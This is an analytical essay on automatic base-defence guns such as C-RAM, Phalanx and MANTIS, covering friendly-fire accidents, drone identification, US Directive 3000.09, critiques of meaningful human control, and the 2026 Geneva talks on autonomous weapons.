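According to Haberler's *Bağdat'ta ABD Büyükelçiliği hava savunması Yeşil Bölge yakınında 2 İHA'yı düşürdü* (2026), the US embassy's defences in Baghdad shot down two drones on 27 October 2026, the wreckage landed in two places, and the authorities opened an inquiry. C-RAM may not have fired that day. None of these reports attributes an injury to the gun's own shells or records a complaint from Iraqi residents, but they are short news items from the day of an attack and could easily miss both. Damage found later, such as a hole in a family's roof, may never be reported.

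Commanders can trade safety on the ground against protection from attack if they know they have the choice. In Modern War Institute's *Understanding the Counterdrone Fight*, Lieutenant Colonels Max Ferguson and Russell Lemler, who commanded bases in Iraq in 2023 and 2024, write that for several months interceptor missiles blew themselves up early or failed to launch when a drone came too near the base. Engineers had programmed this as a safety feature but had not explained it well to commanders. Once commanders understood the settings, they adjusted them case by case and shot down a larger share of the drones.

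### Two accidents with the ship's gun

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, rounds from a Phalanx on the American frigate USS Jarrett hit the battleship USS Missouri. Wikipedia's *USS Jarrett* gives the usual version, that this happened during an Iraqi missile attack before dawn. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it in a false alarm that afternoon. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* confirms one friendly-fire incident involving a Phalanx in that war but does not settle when it happened. The War Zone's version is more convincing because it separates the missile attack from the false alarm and explains what set off the false alarm.

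In that version, Iraqi troops blew up an oil well, and the crew of the British destroyer HMS Exeter mistook the smoke for a sign of a missile. Missouri fired chaff, a cloud of material that reflects radar, as a decoy. The chaff drifted down between the two American ships. Jarrett's crew had already set the Phalanx to engage automatically, and it locked on to the chaff and fired. According to Wikipedia, four rounds hit Missouri, which was two to three miles away, and no one was injured.

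The gun fired because it was in automatic mode, but people had raised the false alarm. A sailor who had to approve the shot might have recognised the chaff. But that sailor would have been expecting a missile and looking at a radar contact where one might be, and could easily have approved the shot.

In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft during an exercise in the Pacific. The aircraft was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx gun, which hit the aircraft instead. Both aviators ejected, and the Yugiri picked them up. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that officials at first suspected a mechanical fault and halted live firing.

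The Japanese inquiry blamed human error, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). It found that the gunnery officer ordered fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain failed to notice the mistake. The article does not specify the gun's mode, though people often describe it as being under manual control. An "order to fire" could mean firing a burst by hand or releasing the gun to fire automatically at whatever it was tracking.

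Time pressure explains little of this incident. According to user-submitted details in Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* (2009), the weather was fine and the target was 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind an aircraft flying at 340 knots, a gap of more than 30 seconds. The officer had several times as long as a C-RAM crew often gets, and knew a friendly aircraft was there.

The risk remains whether the gun fires automatically or on a human order. The Navy has since added cameras to the Phalanx that point where the gun points, and these help crews identify targets by eye, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Despite better equipment, such accidents have still happened with other weapons. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one US Navy fighter and almost hit another, according to The War Zone's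 *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

Shank, Desormeaux, Ferguson and Lemler describe no case of C-RAM hitting or nearly hitting a friendly aircraft. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because theirs are only a handful of public accounts. Ferguson and Lemler wrote that the radar data from their drone engagements are stored on a classified network, and a near miss that hurt nobody would be easy to keep out of the news.

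### Why drones are harder to identify

A mortar bomb can be recognized by its path, which no helicopter or airliner could follow. The crew therefore does not have to check whether the target is a friendly aircraft, but it still has to check for aircraft in the line of fire.

An attack drone flies much as a friendly drone does. Ferguson and Lemler compare the size of the drones that attacked their bases to that of two American surveillance drones, the ScanEagle and the Shadow. Most had propellers, and some flew less than a hundred feet above the ground. Crews judged each radar track by its bearing, altitude, range and speed, which could rule out a bird or a high-flying jet but would be less help in telling two small drones apart. Radars detected some of the larger drones several minutes away, which gave crews far more time than a rocket does. Near airfields, others went unnoticed among the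 air traffic until they were seconds from the base.

An attacker can exploit this. The Jerusalem Post's *How did Iran target a secret CIA site in Iraq* reports that coalition forces tracked a drone to within ten miles of Erbil in April 2021 before it moved into a civilian flight path. The drone then hit a hangar on the base. According to Global Comment, fear of hitting an airliner probably discouraged the Americans from using C-RAM.

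In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. Officials first said the base had mistaken it for an American drone returning at the same time (The New York Times, *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*). The later Army investigation found that the watch team and its camera were following the friendly drone as it landed, and nobody assessed the unknown track on the screen, according to press coverage quoted in Prairie Pundit's *How a killer drone attack went down* (2025). Better identification might have got people into shelter, but they would still have had no gun to fire, because Army Central had turned down the base's request for a system that could shoot down drones, according to Stars and Stripes (2025).

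At Erbil, Desormeaux's radar operators had been spending "entirely too much time" working out whether a drone was friendly. He told them to establish only whether an aircraft had people aboard, and to shoot down any drone that broke the agreed procedures, whoever owned it. He also promised to back them if they destroyed a friendly one. This lets operators decide faster, at the risk of destroying some friendly equipment and perhaps a civilian's drone.

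The rule still depends on recognising every aircraft that carries people, and some of these aircraft now attack the same targets as the gun. In March 2026, according to a security source quoted by Rudaw, US fighter jets destroyed drones that Iran had sent to distract and overwhelm the C-RAM at Erbil. A jet chasing a drone may suddenly leave its planned route, and the gun crew then has to identify the jet from its signals or from a warning by the jet's controllers.

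## Are these weapons under human control, and what precedent do they set?

The same C-RAM gun can be under tight or much looser human control, depending on how its crew operates it. A human is in the loop when the officer on shift approves fire at each incoming round, and on the loop when the crew sets the gun to automatic and watches the screens. With MANTIS, the human is on the loop from the moment the operators activate it.

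Other weapons can also do more on their own than their users let them do. The July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, an attack drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to strike each target.

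### The American rule

The Pentagon has had a written policy on such weapons since November 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) received only administrative changes in 2017, and *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it under the same number in January 2023.

Under the 2023 text, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose targets and fire at them "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, so C-RAM in automatic mode counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank targets and choose when to fire, which is roughly how C-RAM works in manual mode.

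These definitions also help determine how much one permission to fire can cover. A specific group means something like a particular flight of enemy aircraft, while a type of target, such as a model of tank, is too broad. By analogy, an officer who approves fire at five rockets already on the screen has probably selected a specific group, so the gun remains semi-autonomous. If the officer instead approves fire at any mortar bomb that arrives in the next hour, that permission covers a type of target, and the gun is an autonomous weapon for that hour.

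Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before it enters service. The directive waives this review for supervised weapons that fire at equipment, not people, in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses so many rounds or aircraft that the defenders struggle to deal with them all. To qualify, the weapon must protect a base, vehicle or ship with people on it.

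C-RAM meets all of these conditions when it fires at rockets and mortar bombs. It probably needs this exemption, because the separate one for semi-autonomous weapons excludes any weapon with a mode meant to work autonomously. The Pentagon has not confirmed this reading. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

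The exemption removes one layer of approval, but the armed forces still have to test the weapon, review its legality, train its operators and design it so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Commanders also can't move an exempt weapon to a different kind of task without senior approval. An American officer would need that approval, for example, to have a C-RAM gun fire automatically at people outside the fence.

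"Appropriate" has no formal definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the setting. Leaving the term vague is reasonable for a policy that covers weapons from ship guns to attack drones, but it makes it hard for an outsider to show that a particular crew had too little control.

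The definition of a supervised weapon is more demanding, because it requires that operators be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Both guns fire many rounds before anyone can stop them. The damage from those rounds may be acceptable if the line of fire is empty, but if a helicopter is in the way, stopping the gun after a second may be too late. Whether the operator's veto is good enough therefore depends heavily on whether someone cleared the airspace beforehand.

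On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon had until 3 September but does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

### The case for accepting automatic fire, and how far it reaches

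People who accept automatic base defence usually cite five facts. The target is a munition with nobody aboard, and it follows a path that no aircraft could follow. The gun protects a fixed site whose surroundings the crew knows. The crew has too little time to deliberate, but it can stop the gun.

One argument in the German debate is that handing the decision to a machine is acceptable in self-defence, when soldiers are already under attack and would otherwise be hit, but not more widely. The moral difference is that if the crew at a base waits for certainty, the rocket lands on the people they are protecting, whereas a force looking for something to attack can usually wait, look again or go home.

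"Self-defence" can be interpreted broadly, though, and governments have used it to justify whole wars. The American wording is safer in this respect, because "local defense" limits the permission to defending a particular base, ship or vehicle against an attack that is under way.

The five facts hold to different degrees for other targets and weapons:

| Condition | Rockets and mortar bombs fired at a base | Attack drones flying at a base | Weapons sent out to find targets |
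|---|---|---|---|
| The target has nobody aboard | Yes | Yes, if the crew has identified it correctly | Often no |
| The weapon protects a fixed site | Yes | Yes | No |
| The target has a distinct path | Yes | No | Usually no |
| There is no time to deliberate | Yes for rockets from nearby, often no for heavy mortars at long range | Sometimes | Rarely |
| A person can stop the weapon | Yes, but some rounds will already have left the gun | Yes, with the same limit | Only while the radio link works |

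Drones are a harder case because the crew can't rely on the flight path to rule out a friendly aircraft. The argument that there is too little time for human approval is also often weaker, since radars detect some drones several minutes away. With three minutes' warning of a single drone, an officer has time to check what it is and approve the shot. Automatic fire at that drone is hard to defend as a response to a "time-critical" attack, and a single drone can't overwhelm the system.

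The argument is somewhat stronger when many drones arrive together, or when one is detected only seconds from the base. A sensible rule would therefore keep the gun in manual mode against drones by default and let the officer switch to automatic in those two cases, provided the airspace was clear of crewed aircraft. The gun would intercept fewer drones if the officer were slow to switch.

Offensive weapons fail nearly all the conditions. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, shows why it matters which condition is treated as decisive. Since the early 1990s it has been able to home in on enemy radar signals and destroy the radars. The target is equipment, and a radar's signal is distinctive, so someone who cared only about reliable recognition could accept the Harpy as readily as C-RAM. But nobody is under fire when it takes off, and there may be soldiers inside the radar post. The German argument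 would rule it out, and the American exemption for base defence would not cover it.

### Human Rights Watch and the half-second veto

*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It discussed C-RAM and MANTIS but did not include either in the proposed ban. It described them as "automatic" and a step towards autonomy, and said they seemed less dangerous to civilians than other robotic weapons because they stay in one place and destroy munitions.

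The distinction between automatic and autonomous machines came from Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor. He defined an automatic machine as one that carries out a programmed sequence in a structured environment, like a robot arm painting a car, and an autonomous machine as one that operates in an open and unstructured environment. Mortar bombs fit the first description reasonably well because their paths are so predictable. The sky over Erbil doesn't fit it, because airliners, helicopters, fighter jets and friendly drones also fly there. If Human Rights Watch applied Sharkey's test consistently, it might class the same gun as automatic against a mortar bomb and autonomous against a drone.

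Human Rights Watch also had doubts about the supervision. It counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. It said a C-RAM operator would have to certify a target almost instantly. It quoted P. W. Singer, a writer on military robots, who put the time to override C-RAM at half a second and thought few operators would challenge the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong.

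Half a second is probably too short as a general figure, since soldiers have reported having between four and ten seconds. But these longer times don't fully answer the objection, because four seconds is enough to notice that a helicopter is in the way but not to work out why two radars give different readings. A rocket launched from nearby may leave no time.

Automation bias is harder to assess, because the US Army does not appear to have published how often crews overruled the computer or how often they were right to do so. Even with those figures, a low number of interventions could reflect either automation bias or software that was seldom wrong.

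Human approval also gives less protection than it seems to. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft after an officer gave the order to fire. The incident is a good reason not to treat the in-the-loop label as proof of safety, but it doesn't show that automatic fire is safer.

Human Rights Watch could not tell from its sources whether an operator who "monitored" MANTIS could also override it. Nine years later, Watts and Bode reported in their catalogue that operators can shut it down. Human Rights Watch's remaining worry was that even a successful interception can drop fragments on civilians. That is true, but a rocket that gets through can also kill people, and the risk from fragments may be justified if the rocket was going to hit a crowded building.

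### Has human control become meaningless?

Bode and Watts also made a broader criticism in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), which drew on their catalogue of automated features in 28 air defence systems and a close study of failures in which such systems shot down the wrong aircraft. Three of the cases involved the airliners Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. In the fourth, the American Patriot missile system shot down friendly military aircraft.

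Bode and Watts argue that control has become "meaningless" in two senses. In a given engagement, the system is too fast and complex for operators to deliberate, so their control has little significance. Over decades, armed forces have also handed one task after another to machines, so "human control" now means less than it used to. Operators mostly supervise, a small role that becomes extremely difficult when something goes wrong, because they have to understand in seconds what the machine has been doing.

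They add that this practice has set a standard that no one openly chose. The armed forces of at least 89 countries use air defence systems, and as these become familiar, a brief chance to press a stop button starts to seem like an appropriate amount of control. If diplomats then write a treaty that demands meaningful control, everyone may already understand the phrase to mean very little.

The account of how supervision fails is persuasive, but it is less clear how much of it applies to C-RAM. In every case the victim was an aircraft that a person or system had mistaken for a threat, and a mortar bomb is very hard to confuse with an airliner. Bode and Watts also chose the cases because they ended badly, so the cases can show what goes wrong but not how often it happens, or whether crews with less automation would have made fewer mistakes.

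The catalogue has a different weakness, which is that a list of technical features provides only part of the evidence needed to show that control has shrunk over time. That claim depends on what operators used to do and what they do now. Open sources can establish that C-RAM has an automatic mode, but not how many hours crews spend in it. Bode and Watts reasonably answer that secrecy is part of the problem, and they ask governments to make these practices public.

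The Pentagon's directive gives some support to Bode and Watts's claim about precedent. The US Navy first put the Phalanx on a ship in 1980 and American forces took it to Iraq in 2005, both well before the policy of 2012. The exemption fits these guns so closely that its drafters very likely had them in mind. Bode and Watts describe the new standard as unspoken, but the United States has written much of its version down, with limits on the target, the place and the kind of attack. The directive does not specify how good the supervision has to be.

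Bode and Watts propose three conditions to fill that gap. Operators need to understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong. They need to understand the situation around them. They also need to be able to question the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it, and to abort.

Training could give C-RAM crews the required understanding of the system, and the Sentinel radar and airspace controllers help them understand the surrounding situation. C-RAM is weakest on the crew's ability to question the machine. Crews may have time to do so after a distant launch, but even well-trained crews will not have time once the rocket is in range.

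Defenders of the guns reply that people exercise control earlier, when they place the gun, draw its defended area, block off dangerous directions and decide when to allow automatic fire. Bode and Watts recognise that control has technical and situational parts, but they treat what the operator can do at the moment of firing as decisive. The defenders have the better argument when the targets are rockets and mortar bombs, a class so narrow that people can make most of the judgments in advance, except whether an aircraft is in the way. With drones, nobody can know in advance which of the slow objects near an airfield will be hostile, so Bode and Watts have the stronger case there.

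### Is the exemption spreading?

The written American exemption already goes beyond the usual case for C-RAM. Under the 2023 text, the weapon need not be at the base it protects, as long as a network connects them. Another clause covers supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed ships. Since these have no crew to save, only the value of the equipment and its mission can justify defending them. That may be enough to justify shooting down a missile automatically, but it justifies much less risk to passing aircraft than saving lives would.

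Officials buying these defences are also under pressure to move quickly. In a memorandum dated 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as operational risks. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes measures on radio frequencies, software approvals and safety reviews, but none that changes who approves a shot. A hurried safety review could still miss a confusing screen or a badly chosen default, and an operator with four seconds to respond can't make up for either.

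It is much less certain that base defence has led to autonomous attack. The Harpy existed more than a decade before C-RAM reached Iraq. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia has used an attack drone, the V2U, that can choose and strike targets without an operator. The obvious motive is that jamming cuts the radio link. Base-defence guns were not needed to justify either weapon. The Altius is evidence against such a shift, since its users reportedly still require a person's approval, although the technology could work without it. Just Security interprets current policy as not authorising offensive fully autonomous weapons, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly said that it doesn't deploy any.

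CSIS wants the term "autonomous weapon" to cover the software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the drone or missile that strikes. This change could matter more for C-RAM than any of the examples above, because reviewers who looked only at the gun would miss errors in the radars and command software it relies on, such as a bad radar track or a wrongly drawn defended area.

### The talks in Geneva

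Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. They met again in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to consider what could form the basis of a future agreement (Travers, 2026, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so.

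The proposal failed. Members decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States for resisting stronger language. The countries agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

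The meeting therefore created no new legal limit on C-RAM or MANTIS, and no exemption for them. Whether a later treaty covered them would depend largely on its definitions. If negotiators adopted the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, the treaty would cover both systems whenever they fired automatically, and governments that wanted to keep them would have to secure an exception for local defence. If negotiators used Human Rights Watch's 2012 distinction, the guns could be classed as merely automatic and left out of the treaty, and no one would have to decide how much supervision they need.
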